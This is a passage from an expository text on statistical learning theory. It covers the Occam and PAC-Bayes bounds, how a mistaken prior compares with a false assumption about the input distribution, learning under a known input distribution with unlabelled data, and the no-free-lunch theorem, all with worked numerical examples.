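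In another test, they discarded every function above a complexity cap. As they raised the cap beyond the target's complexity, the random picker's error rose with it, while the σ = 1 network's error hardly changed. A strong enough weighting can thus have the same effect as restricting the class.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) describe two further checks in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the study. First, they multiplied the measured prior by the chance that a function of each complexity fits m random examples, and the result closely matched the complexities of the functions that trained networks found. Most of the preference in this small system is therefore present before training starts, although they do not rule out that gradient descent adds some. Second, they trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small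 colour photographs, and a larger σ again gave worse test results. They could not compute the likelihoods for images, so the explanation there rests on analogy with the seven-bit case.

### The Occam bound

A learner can have a badly chosen prior and still have a true guarantee. The simplest example is the Occam bound, named after the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. Let P be any weighting of a countable set of hypotheses, fixed before the data arrive, and let err_S(h) be the training error, the fraction of the m training examples that h gets wrong. Then for every D, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

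err_D(h) ≤ err_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The proof starts with one fixed hypothesis h, which errs on each example independently with probability err_D(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, the chance that h's training error falls short of err_D(h) by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). We then divide the permitted failure probability δ among the hypotheses by weight, giving h the share δP(h). Setting e^(−2mt²) = δP(h) and solving for t gives the square root in the bound. The chance that the bound fails for at least one hypothesis is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ because the weights add up to at most 1.

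With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.022 for a hypothesis of weight 2^(−10) and about 0.187 for one of weight 2^(−1000). Reducing the second term to 0.022 would take about 700,000 examples, 70 times as many.

The proof requires that the weights in P add up to at most 1 and that nobody adjusted them after looking at the sample. It holds whether the target's weight is large or tiny. Its only assumption about D is that the examples are drawn independently from it and that future inputs come from it too. Two learners with opposite priors can therefore apply the bound to the same sample, and each has a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ.

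P must be fixed before the data are seen. Suppose the labels of 10,000 different inputs are coin flips, so that every rule has a true error of 50 per cent. After seeing the flips, someone writes down a rule that reproduces them all and gives it the weight 1. The formula then puts the rule's true error at no more than 1.2 per cent, which is false. A prior fixed beforehand would have to spread its weight over the 2^10,000 ways the coins could fall. With equal shares the added term is 0.59, so the bound is true but useless, because it is above 50 per cent. Sterkenburg discusses the same trick as the subfamily problem, which philosophers of science have debated since 1994. He replies that such guarantees concern what will probably happen when a sample is drawn, given choices made before the draw.

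### PAC-Bayes bounds and priors that depend on D

The Occam bound treats each hypothesis on its own, even if many nearly identical ones fit the data. PAC-Bayes bounds remove this limitation by having the learner output a distribution Q over hypotheses. For each new input, the learner draws a hypothesis h from Q and predicts with h, so its error is the average error of the hypotheses under Q. The bound replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q. This divergence measures how far Q has moved from the learner's prior P.

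Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use a version that is linear in the divergence. For any β between 0 and 1 and any P, both fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

err_D(Q) ≤ err_S(Q)/β + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2β(1 − β)m).

If Q puts everything on one hypothesis, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), just as in the Occam bound. Spreading Q out makes it smaller. Suppose 1,024 hypotheses have equal prior weight and 64 of them fit the sample perfectly. Choosing one of the 64 gives a divergence of ln 1,024 = 6.9, while choosing evenly among them gives ln 16 = 2.8. The linear form is also much tighter than the square-root form when the training error is zero. With β = 1/2, m = 10,000 and a single hypothesis of weight 2^(−10), the linear form gives 0.002 and the square-root form gives 0.022. However, with β = 1/2 the linear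 form doubles any training error.

For a fixed learning rule, the expected value of this bound is smallest when P is the average of the outputs Q that the rule would produce over all possible samples. Dziugaite and colleagues call this the oracle prior, because computing it requires knowing the distribution of the data. Beliefs about D enter here through the prior, and an error in them does limited harm. If someone computes the prior as if the inputs were Gaussian, when they are nothing like Gaussian, the bound is loose but still holds, since "every valid prior yields a valid bound", as Dziugaite and colleagues write.

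Even the oracle prior may not give a useful bound. In one example, a linear classifier learns from 100 examples, each with a few informative coordinates and many noisy ones. The algorithm takes large steps at first and smaller ones later, so noise from the earliest examples stays in the final weights. A prior chosen before seeing any of the data cannot account for that noise, and the bound exceeds 1 even with full knowledge of D. Using the first 24 examples to choose the prior and the other 76 to compute the bound lowers the expected bound to about 0.15. This is valid because the prior still does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. The classifier itself can train on all 100. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the same approach gave an error bound of 11 per cent, when the best published bound at the time was 46 per cent.

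### What each kind of mistake costs

A poor prior loosens these bounds but leaves them true, whereas a false assumption about the input distribution can make a guarantee false. The label-counting learner for thresholds and the low-degree algorithm both have valid guarantees under uniform inputs, but both failed under other distributions however many examples they received. Neither guarantee had a term that could grow to reflect the mismatch, because the assumption about D was a premise of the guarantee.

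A poor prior still does harm in practice. The σ = 8 network made more errors, regardless of what one could prove about it, and a bound of 0.59 on an error rate is too high to be useful.

Some theorems also assume that the learner's prior knowledge is correct. The basic PAC guarantee, for example, covers only targets in H. Suppose the learner for thresholds meets a target that is positive only from 0.2 to 0.5, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1. It places its threshold near 0.2, labels everything above that positive, and errs on half of all inputs, although the theorem's bound after 60 examples was 5 per cent. The false premise was that the target is a threshold, since the input distribution met every requirement. Guarantees that compare true error with training error still hold, because the training error is also near 50 per cent, which makes the failure detectable.

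Fresh labelled examples protect against both kinds of mistake. If a hypothesis is already fixed, its error on 10,000 new examples from D is within 1.2 percentage points of its true error, with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of its prior weight or the shape of D. Such a test can detect that a learner has failed, but it cannot restore the guarantee that the learner would succeed.

### When the theorem assumes the prior is correct

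Assumptions about the input distribution are hardest to separate from prior knowledge in Bayesian average-case analysis. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, study how the expected error falls with more examples when the target is drawn at random from the prior. Their results depend on both the prior and the particular inputs the learner sees. Haussler, Opper and colleagues, in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, use an average-case model to connect VC theory with the learning curves that physicists had derived.

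A short argument shows what the prior does in such a theorem. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and predicts the label to which those hypotheses give more total prior weight. Let p be the share of their weight on the other label. If the target really is drawn from P, the learner errs with probability p. The label then gives on average p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits of information about the target, which is at least 2p because p is at most 1/2. All the labels together can give at most H(P) bits, where H(P) is the entropy of P, the average of log₂(1/P(f)). The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most H(P)/2 for any sequence of inputs chosen without regard to the target, and hence for every D.

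A prior over the 1,024 parities of ten bits might give weight 0.9 to the constant parity and divide the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. Its entropy is 1.47 bits, so if the prior is right, the learner makes at most half that many mistakes on average, or 0.73 in total. But suppose the targets are in fact spread evenly over all 1,024 parities, and the first ten inputs each contain a single −1, in a different position each time. Each label then shows whether one particular bit belongs to the parity, and it is equally likely to be either value, whatever the earlier labels were. Every learner therefore makes five mistakes on average on these ten inputs, so the bound of 0.73 does not hold.

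A wrong prior can therefore make a guarantee false. But the same learner, with the same prior, also has a guarantee that does not average over targets. Each time the learner errs, at least half of the surviving weight supported the wrong label and is removed. The target's weight is never removed, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/P(f)) mistakes on any target f. This bound is 13 for every parity except the constant one, and it holds for any inputs and however the targets are chosen. A poor prior makes the bound larger but not false.

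In both theorems P describes the learner, but in the first it also describes how targets arise. That makes it an assumption about the world, like "the inputs are Gaussian", except that it concerns f instead of D. The contrast is therefore between a theorem's premises and the learner's settings, and only roughly between distributions and priors. Assumptions about D are usually premises and priors are usually only settings, but in average-case theorems a prior is both.

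### Guarantees relative to a model

Distribution-free theorems also require some restriction, which Sterkenburg (2024), in an earlier paper with the same main title and the subtitle *The Core Argument*, locates in the hypothesis class H. Agnostic guarantees hold for every distribution D, but they compare the learner only with the best hypothesis in H. The learner's true error is the error of that best hypothesis plus the gap between the two. The theorems bound this gap, but only knowledge of the subject can suggest whether H contains a hypothesis with low error.

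Sterkenburg calls such guarantees model-relative, where the model is the chosen hypothesis class. An absolute justification would instead show that a learner works in every situation. The no-free-lunch theorems rule this out, because every learner does badly in some situation where another does well. The guarantees can therefore support only advice of the form "given that you take these hypotheses seriously, this is a good way to choose among them". People use prior knowledge to pick the class before seeing the data. They also use it earlier, when they choose which features to record and how to count errors, and when they decide to treat the examples as independent draws from a fixed D. Sterkenburg concedes that deep learning fits this picture poorly, since practitioners often find architectures by trial and error and understand little about the preferences these create.

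From this he derives a qualified argument for simplicity. Distribution-free guarantees get stronger as the VC dimension shrinks, so anyone who wants them has a reason to choose a simple class. Simplicity here is a property of the class as a whole, rather than of the individual rules in it. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, yet as a class they can fit any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. Conversely, a class that contains only a few rules is simple even if each rule is very complicated.

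The 2026 paper extends the case to regularization, which accepts a somewhat worse fit to get a simpler hypothesis. The learner arranges a large class into a sequence of subclasses H₁, H₂ and so on, and gives each a weight w(n). It then minimizes the training error plus a penalty proportional to √((d_n + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ))/m), where d_n is the VC dimension of H_n. If each subclass contains a single hypothesis, the penalty varies between subclasses only with the weights and has the form of the Occam bound.

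The philosopher John Norton objects that a preference for simplicity is only a stand-in for facts about the domain, and is good only where those facts hold. A 2022 study by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues seems to support him, finding that a complexity penalty improves the provable bounds if the truth lies in a simple subclass and worsens them if it lies in a complex one. Sterkenburg answers that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. He considers 100 nested subclasses with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05. If the best hypothesis lies in the 25th subclass, the penalised learner's error term is about 44 per cent smaller than that of a learner that minimises training error over the whole class. If it lies in the 100th, the term is about 2 per cent larger. The penalised learner has the better bound for 95 of the 100 subclasses.

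These figures compare guarantees, not actual errors, and Sterkenburg admits that losing only 2 per cent helps little if the bound for the whole class was already too weak to use. He adds that the learner can see which subclass its choice came from. Early subclasses have tight bounds, so a low training error there is trustworthy and a high one is a reason to start again, while a choice from far down the sequence suggests that the ordering was bad. He has not proved that no method without such a penalty could match these guarantees. Still, the argument explains how a preference can be useful without being true. Sterkenburg borrows a remark from the statistician Peter Grünwald that a strategy can be "clever" or "stupid" but cannot be true or false. The assumption that the inputs are uniform, by contrast, is a claim about the distribution and can be false.

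### The two notions compared

Unlabelled data can count against an assumption about D. If x₂ always equals x₁, twenty inputs are enough to make uniform bits implausible, because two uniform bits would agree twenty times in a row with a probability of only about one in a million. In the textbook model, where any target may accompany any D, unlabelled inputs cannot show whether the target is a majority, a parity or anything else, however many there are, so testing a preference among targets requires labels.

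| | Distributional assumption | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What is it about? | The source of the inputs, D | The rule that labels them, f |
| Who holds it? | The analyst, as a premise of a proof; sometimes also a designer who builds an algorithm around it | The learner, whether or not anyone intended it |
| Can unlabelled data test it? | Yes, in part: inputs can refute it but seldom confirm it | No, unless a further assumption links f to D |
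| What does its failure cost? | Guarantees that rely on it may be false | More examples, more errors and looser bounds; a false guarantee only where the theorem assumes the prior is right |

A mistaken preference can go unnoticed until D changes. In the majority example with x₂ = x₁, a learner that favours short rules will choose "copy x₁", and both its training error and its bound will be low. If the bits later become independent, the rule is wrong on a quarter of inputs. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* describes this pattern in image recognition and other hard problems. A simple solution to such a problem often relies on a superficial feature of the training setting, even when it passes every test on held-out data. The paper therefore proposes a preference against simple solutions to these problems, applied by first training a deliberately small network and treating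 whatever it solves easily as a likely shortcut.

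## When the learner knows the input distribution

An assumption about D is usually a premise in a proof, and the learner never sees it. A learner can also have D itself, as an extra input alongside its labelled examples, and then the assumption begins to resemble prior knowledge. The phrase "learning under the uniform distribution" can describe any of these arrangements:

- Only the proof uses D. A learner that memorises labels runs the same way whatever the inputs are. That 51 examples are enough when D is uniform over ten numbers is a fact about the learner, not something it relies on.
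- The designer builds D into the algorithm. The low-degree algorithm computes averages that equal Fourier coefficients only under uniform inputs, and it cannot adjust to another distribution.
- The algorithm takes D as an input. It receives a description of D, or so many unlabelled inputs that it can reconstruct D, and adapts to what it receives.

When the algorithm takes D as an input, the learner and its sample size can in effect be different for each D. This is an idealised form of semi-supervised learning, in which a learner has some labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs, which are easier to obtain. Any limit on what a learner can do when it knows D exactly also applies to a learner with only a finite unlabelled sample. Balcan and Blum (2005) remark that unlabelled data are useless if D is known to be uniform, because the learner can generate its own.

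### Covers

D determines how often two functions g and h disagree:

d_D(g, h) = Pr[g(x) ≠ h(x)], with x drawn from D.

An ε-cover of H is a set of functions in H such that every function in H differs from some member of the set on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Benedek and Itai (1991) proved in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* that a class is learnable under a known D if and only if it has a finite ε-cover for every ε > 0. Based on an earlier version of their work, Kulkarni (1989) had pointed out that mathematicians already knew this condition as finite metric entropy.

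The learner in their proof builds an ε/2-cover and outputs the member that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled sample. For thresholds with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the twenty thresholds 0.025, 0.075, …, 0.975 form such a cover. Some member of the cover has a true error of at most ε/2, and with enough examples every member whose error exceeds ε makes more mistakes on the sample than that one. The learner needs a number of labels at most proportional to (log N + log(1/δ))/ε, where N is the size of the cover.

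A counting argument from *Relatively Smart II* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) shows why a finite cover is also necessary. Suppose H contains 2^(m+1) functions, any two of which disagree on more than a fraction γ of inputs. Once the m training inputs are fixed, there are at most 2^m ways to label them, so the learner has at most 2^m possible outputs. No output can be within γ/2 of two of these functions, because the two would then be within γ of each other. The learner's error therefore exceeds γ/2 for at least half of the functions, and its average error over all of them is at least γ/4. If H has no finite γ-cover, it contains such a collection for every m, so no number of examples brings the error below γ/4 for every target.

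### Finite subsets of the interval

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and H contains, for every finite set of inputs, the function that labels that set positive and everything else negative. H shatters every finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite and no sample size works for every D. But if D is uniform, a random input falls in any given finite set with probability zero, so any two functions in H agree on it with probability one. The function that labels everything negative is therefore an ε-cover by itself for every ε, and a learner that outputs it has zero error without seeing any examples.

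The same class is much harder if D is uniform over 1,000 particular numbers. H can label these in every possible way, and 500 examples leave at least 500 of them unseen. Even a learner that knows D can only guess the labels of the unseen numbers, so on average over all labellings it errs on at least a quarter of inputs. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi, 2019) proves that knowing D gives no advantage for the class of all functions on a domain.

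Learning can also be easy under one D even when training error is far from true error. Suppose the target is "always no" and the sample has sixty inputs drawn uniformly. The function that is positive on exactly those sixty numbers gets every training example wrong, but its true error is zero. Finite VC dimension prevents this through uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for all functions in H at once, but learning under a known D does not require uniform convergence.

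If H also contains the complements of these functions, which are negative on a finite set and positive everywhere else, then "always no" and "always yes" together form a cover, and one label is enough to choose between them. But if the target is "always yes", a learner that ignores D and outputs any function that fits its sample may choose the function that is positive only on the training inputs, which is wrong on every new input.

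### How many labels knowing D saves

Knowing D helps only modestly in learning thresholds. Let g be the probability that D assigns to the interval between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. The true threshold θ lies in this interval. A learner that knows D can choose the point that splits this probability in half, so its error is at most g/2. A learner that chooses the smallest positive example can have error up to g, when θ is just above the largest negative example.

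If the learner knows D and D gives no single point positive probability, the number of examples that suffices falls by half, from ln(1/δ)/ε to ln(1/δ)/(2ε), or from 60 to 30 for ε = δ = 0.05. Knowing D doesn't reduce the number needed under the two-point distribution used to prove the lower bound of 57 examples, because the learner still has to see the rare point.

Ben-David, Lu and Pál proved in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008) that, for thresholds and unions of intervals on the line, knowing the input distribution D reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor if D is smooth. They conjectured that a similar limit holds for every hypothesis class and every D, without assumptions about how the labels relate to D.

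Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, confirmed a weaker version of the conjecture, in which the factor may depend on the class, and refuted the stronger one, in which a single constant covers all classes. For a finite class that contains "always yes" and "always no", some learner that is not told D needs at most O(ln |H|) times as many labels as the best learner that is told D. For a class of finite VC dimension d, the factor is O(d log(1/ε)). Both results allow the learner without D twice the error, and without this allowance they fail even for simple classes.

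Their counterexample uses projections, which are functions that copy one bit of the input. There are n projections on n-bit strings, and their VC dimension is log₂ n, rounded down. In the version Golovnev and colleagues analyse, all bits are independent under the distribution P_i, bit i is 1 with probability 1/2, and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/100. The target may be any of the n projections.

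Suppose the learner knows that D is P_i. If the target is not bit i, "always 0" has an error of 1 per cent, so the learner only needs to find out whether the target is bit i. It compares bit i with five labels, outputs bit i if all five match, and outputs "always 0" otherwise. Any other target matches bit i on half the inputs, so it passes this test with probability 1/32. Five labels are therefore enough to reach 1 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence, however large n is.

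A learner that does not know i has to find it among n candidates. With a million bits and five examples, two of them positive, about 97 of the other bits are likely to match all five labels by chance. If the target is bit i, each of these bits predicts the wrong label on half of all inputs, and the sample does not distinguish them from bit i. Golovnev and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed without knowing D grows in proportion to log n, which matches the upper bound given by the VC dimension.

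The gap grows without limit as the number of bits increases, but it grows slowly. For a million bits, 14 labels are enough for a learner that knows everything except i. Unlabelled inputs can close the gap, because the bit that equals 1 half the time stands out from the others. From 30 unlabelled inputs, the learner can identify that bit with more than 99 per cent probability, and five labels are then enough.

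A finite unlabelled sample is still weaker than exact knowledge of D. If a learner succeeds with ℓ labelled examples and u unlabelled inputs, an ordinary learner can take ℓ + u labelled examples and ignore the labels on u of them. A fixed number of unlabelled inputs therefore cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable, whereas exact knowledge of D can, as it does for projections on strings of unlimited length. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) criticises earlier studies for giving learners the exact D and suggesting that plenty of unlabelled data would do as well.

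### Matching guarantees that unlabelled data can certify

In 2011, Darnstädt and Simon asked whether a "smart" learner could, without being told D, do nearly as well for every D as the best learner that is told D. They found one that succeeds for most distributions, but the projection example rules out success for all of them. In *Relatively Smart*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) attribute this failure to distributions that can't be told apart from an unlabelled sample. A learner tailored to D may do badly under another distribution D′ that looks the same, so nobody can verify that its error will be low before obtaining labels.

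They therefore compare a learner only with error guarantees that someone could check. A certifier is a function that takes m unlabelled inputs and returns an estimate of the tailored learner's error. It must be sound, which means that under every distribution, including those the learner was not tailored to, its average estimate is at least the learner's expected error on the hardest target after training on m labelled examples. A learner is "relatively smart" if it roughly matches the best certifiable error for every distribution D, though it may use more examples.

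For example, suppose each function in H gives one label to 9,900 of the 10,000 possible inputs and the other label to the remaining 100. If inputs are uniform, a learner that always predicts the most common label in its sample has an expected error of about 2 per cent after one example. But if D is uniform over only 200 inputs, and half of these have the minority label, the same learner is wrong about half the time. Ten unlabelled inputs cannot rule this out, because ten draws from 200 inputs contain no repeat about four times in five. A hundred draws from 200 inputs would contain about 25 matching pairs on average, compared with about half a pair for draws from all 10,000. Certifying the 2 per cent error therefore takes about 100 unlabelled inputs, which is the square root of 10,000.

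The same square root appears in the general result. Dughmi and Pour show that the one-inclusion graph learner, a method from the 1990s, is relatively smart. It takes the training inputs together with the new input and chooses predictions that minimise the worst-case error when any one label is hidden. If m unlabelled inputs certify an error c, this learner reaches an error of at most 2.72c + η with about 2.72m²/η labelled examples, for any η between 0 and 1.

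The m² comes from comparing D with a pool of somewhat more than m² inputs drawn from D. A sample of m inputs from the pool rarely contains a repeat, so the certifier cannot distinguish the pool from D, and its guarantee must also hold for the pool. A learner with about m² labelled examples from the pool has seen a large part of it. For some classes, no learner can succeed with substantially fewer than m² labels.

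*Relatively Smart II* extends this to every learner that outputs a function in H consistent with its sample, but with much worse constants. The error is at most 128c + η after 256(m + 1)²/η examples, which is 26 million examples for m = 100 and η = 0.1. The bound is uninformative unless c is below 0.8 per cent.

Unlabelled inputs can replace all of the additional labels. Dughmi and Pour construct a learner that reaches an error of c + η with m labels and 2m(m + 1)/η unlabelled inputs. In the same case, that is 100 labels and 202,000 unlabelled inputs. The learner pools all its inputs, finds the best learner for the uniform distribution on that pool, and applies it to the labelled examples.

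No general efficient way to do this calculation is known, and *Relatively Smart II* proves that one common approach cannot work. In this approach, the learner can explore H only by submitting labelled samples to a routine that returns a function in H with the fewest mistakes on them. With polynomially many such requests, no learner can reduce the number of labels much below m² for every class, even if it knows D exactly. The hard case is a class of nearly constant functions, like the one with 10,000 inputs, plus one random function. When the target is the random function, some nearly constant function almost always fits the submitted sample at least as well, so the routine returns that instead. A learner with a direct description of H would not face this obstacle.

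### Whether learners must infer D

Learners that do well without being told D might have to infer it from their samples. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2025) examines this idea. Inferring D here means estimating the disagreement d_D(g, h) for pairs of functions in H, not recovering all of D.

In the distribution-free setting, the classes H that can be learned are exactly those for which all these disagreements can be estimated. If H has finite VC dimension, the fraction of sample inputs on which g and h differ is close to d_D(g, h) for all pairs at once. The sample makes these estimates possible, but a learner need not compute them. The smallest-positive learner, for example, never estimates a probability.

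The equivalence breaks down when D comes from a known family of distributions. In the 2023 version, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues compare two weaker kinds of estimation that need to be accurate only for most functions in H. If the estimator also identifies the functions for which it is accurate, and covers of bounded size exist, then H is learnable. If H is learnable, then accurate estimates for most functions are possible, but it may be impossible to identify those functions. Neither converse holds, so a learner must infer something about D, but not always enough to know which of its estimates are accurate.

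There is still no complete account of which classes are learnable over which families of distributions. Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class is learnable over a family if a single bound on the size of its covers holds for every distribution in the family. Projections on longer and longer strings are a counterexample, since two functions always form a cover but the number of labels needed grows with the length of the strings. Dudley and colleagues had already published a closely related counterexample in 1994. Darnstädt and colleagues note that the 1994 proof applies only to learners that must output a function in the class, while their own proof applies to all learners.

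### Assumptions that link D to the target

In all the results so far, knowing D does not rule out any target f in H. Balcan and Blum call this a "complete disconnect" between D and f. From D, the learner can work out only how often the functions in H disagree with each other, which lets it build a small cover of H or choose a function near the middle of those that fit the data. To gain more, the learner needs an assumption under which D carries information about f.

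Under the cluster assumption, which is common, inputs in the same dense region share a label. Under a margin assumption, few or no inputs lie close to the boundary between positive and negative. Balcan and Blum's framework covers both. It gives each hypothesis a compatibility score, which measures how well the hypothesis suits D, and restricts the learner to hypotheses with high scores.

Assumptions like the cluster assumption concern the pair (D, f). Suppose half of the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and half between 0.6 and 1, and the label changes at θ = 0.5. Each cluster has a single label, so the cluster assumption holds. Moving θ to 0.2 while keeping D the same breaks it, because the left cluster now contains both labels. Keeping θ at 0.5 but making D uniform between 0 and 1 also breaks it. The assumption depends on both D and f, so it is neither purely a distributional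 assumption nor purely a preference among targets.

A learner that knows D needs far fewer labels if it also makes the cluster assumption, which links D to the labels. With these two clusters, it needs just one label from each, and six random examples include both clusters with 97 per cent probability.

| What the learner has besides labels | Labels that suffice for thresholds, ε = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
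| Nothing | 60 |
| D | 30 |
| D, and a true assumption that each cluster has one label | 6 |

The advantage often disappears as labels accumulate, because the learner can also find the clusters from labelled examples. *Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) points out that for any fixed gap between clusters, enough labelled data make unlabelled data superfluous. Unlabelled data help when the gap is too narrow to detect from the available labelled examples. Under one formal version of the cluster assumption, Ben-David and colleagues find that knowing D reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor on the order of the number of dimensions. Larger gains are possible for more specific sets of distributions. Göpfert and colleagues construct problems in which the excess error falls exponentially with the number of labels ℓ if the learner also has unlabelled inputs, but only as 1/√ℓ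 without them.

If the assumed link between the input distribution and the labels is false, it can cause errors that more labels cannot correct. For example, if θ is 0.2 and the learner considers only thresholds that do not split either cluster, it errs on at least a quarter of all inputs however many labels it receives. Ben-David and colleagues prove more generally that if the compatible hypotheses do not include an ε-cover of H, then for some target in H the learner's error stays at or above ε with any number of labels.

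Even data that form two natural groups can mislead. Ben-David and colleagues consider positive and negative inputs that follow two Gaussians of equal size and variance 1, with means 2 and 0. The best threshold is at 1, which is the densest point of the combined data, so a learner that looks for a sparse region will avoid it. In another of their examples, the means are 0 and 4 and the standard deviations 1 and 2. The best threshold errs on about 8.5 per cent of inputs and the one at the sparsest point between the groups on about 10.7 per cent. (The paper gives 0.17 and 0.21, which match the sum of the two groups' error rates rather than their average.)

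A learner can also use the link as a preference instead of a restriction, by giving most of its prior weight to hypotheses that respect the clusters and spreading the rest over the others. The Occam bound applies as long as the learner sets the weights from D, or from a separate unlabelled sample, before it sees the labelled examples. If the clusters turn out to be irrelevant to the labels, the learner needs more labelled examples but can still find the right threshold.

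## Uniform over inputs and uniform over functions

An input distribution is uniform when every input is equally likely, and a prior is uniform when every target function is equally likely. Uniform inputs make DNF formulas and many other classes easier to learn, whereas a uniform prior over all functions makes learning impossible.

### Two distributions

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, write P_X for the input distribution, called D in earlier sections, and P_F for a distribution over target functions. They draw a function F once from P_F, then draw inputs X from P_X independently of F. The learner's accuracy is the probability that its output agrees with F on a fresh input, averaged over both distributions.

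Drawing a function from a P_F that is uniform over all functions is the same as flipping a fair coin once for each possible input and keeping the result as that input's label. This works for any P_X, so either distribution can change while the other stays the same.

| | Every function equally likely | Some functions likelier than others |
|---|---|---|
| **Every input equally likely** | Random bit strings with coin-flip labels | Random bit strings labelled by a randomly chosen parity |
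| **Some inputs likelier than others** | Scanned digits with coin-flip labels | Scanned digits labelled odd or even |

Most theorems about uniform inputs belong to the top row but to neither column, because they have no P_F.

In the parity problem in the top row, which is Abbe and Sandon's own example, P_F is uniform over the parities. Parities are a tiny fraction of all functions, so this P_F is far from uniform over all functions.

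### The no-free-lunch theorem on eight inputs

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when their performance is averaged uniformly over all targets. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, and an example with three-bit inputs is enough to show why it holds.

There are eight such inputs, and 2⁸ = 256 functions that label them. Suppose a learner has seen five of the inputs with their labels. Eight of the 256 functions agree with those labels, one for each way of labelling the three unseen inputs. If P_F is uniform over all 256, these eight are equally likely, whatever the five labels were.

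The learner must now choose labels for the unseen inputs. Whichever labels it chooses, one of the eight functions agrees with all three, three functions disagree with one of them, three disagree with two, and one disagrees with all three. The learner's average error on the unseen inputs is therefore

(1 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1)/8 = 1/2.

The calculation does not depend on how the learner made its choice. A learner that predicts the most common label in its sample and one that predicts the least common label both get 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, work through the case of six seen inputs and two unseen ones and get the same result.

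The calculation gave the unseen inputs equal weight, but the result does not depend on this. Suppose P_X produces the three unseen inputs in the proportions 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The learner's prediction for each input is still wrong under exactly four of the eight functions, so the average error is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 1/2, as before. P_X also determines which five inputs the learner sees, but it does so independently of F, so the selection gives no information about the missing labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the original theorems also allow any input distribution and average uniformly only over the labelling.

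The theorem concerns only unseen inputs. If inputs are uniform and the learner remembers the five labels it has seen, its average error over all eight inputs is 3/8 × 1/2, or about 19 per cent. Wolpert considers error on unseen inputs the more natural measure of generalisation. Most learning theory counts all inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no clear advantage in excluding seen inputs when labels are noisy, since the learner still has something to estimate on them.

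Suppose the inputs stay uniform but P_F is now uniform over the eight parities of three bits. Any two different parities disagree on exactly four of the eight inputs, so they can't agree on five. Only one parity therefore fits the five labels, and a learner that finds it makes no errors on the unseen inputs. Changing P_F alone has reduced the error from 1/2 to 0.

Changing P_X alone affects only how many draws the learner needs to see five different inputs. The average is about 7 if all eight inputs are equally likely, and about 11 if one input has half of the probability and the other seven share the rest equally.

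A small class is easy for a learner that checks which functions fit, but not necessarily for other learners. Abbe and Sandon define a quantity called cross-predictability, which measures how well one function drawn from P_F predicts another:

CP = E[(E[F(X)F′(X)])²],

where the inner average is over inputs X and the outer one over independent functions F and F′. With uniform inputs and uniformly random functions, CP is 2^(−n), the lowest possible value. It is also 2^(−n) for random parities, since two of them are identical with probability 2^(−n) and otherwise uncorrelated. Abbe and Sandon show that a very low CP defeats noisy gradient descent when each step averages over many examples, even though a simple search can identify a parity.

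### Wolpert's case for the uniform average

Nobody thinks that real labels are coin flips, so the theorem might seem to have little bearing on practice. Wolpert nevertheless gives the uniform average a special role. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, together with the 1996 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, makes roughly this argument:

1. When choosing a learner, what matters is its expected error on unseen inputs, given the data in hand.
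2. This error depends on how well the learner's guesses match the probabilities of the possible targets given those data, and therefore on P_F.
3. If P_F is uniform, every learner has the same expected error.
4. The real P_F may not be uniform, but a non-uniform P_F could favour any learner over any other. Averaged over all possible P_F, all learners are equal again.
5. Anyone who prefers one learner to another must therefore give a reason to think that the real P_F favours it.

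The fourth premise gives uniformity its special status. In the three-bit case, a prior is a list of 256 weights that add up to 1. Averaging evenly over all such lists gives each function a weight of 1/256, because nothing distinguishes one function from another. Picking a prior at random and then a target from that prior is therefore the same as picking a target uniformly. In 1996 Wolpert concluded that uniform distributions over targets are the average case and not a pathological one. In his 2020 chapter, he insists that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating a uniform distribution, which he uses as a tool for comparing learners.

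Wolpert is right that showing P_F to be non-uniform does not by itself justify any learner. For example, suppose the target is equally likely to be any of the eight parities or their negations. These are only 16 of the 256 functions. Yet after two different training inputs, every unseen label is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so every learner still averages an error of 1/2. (After five, the target is known.)

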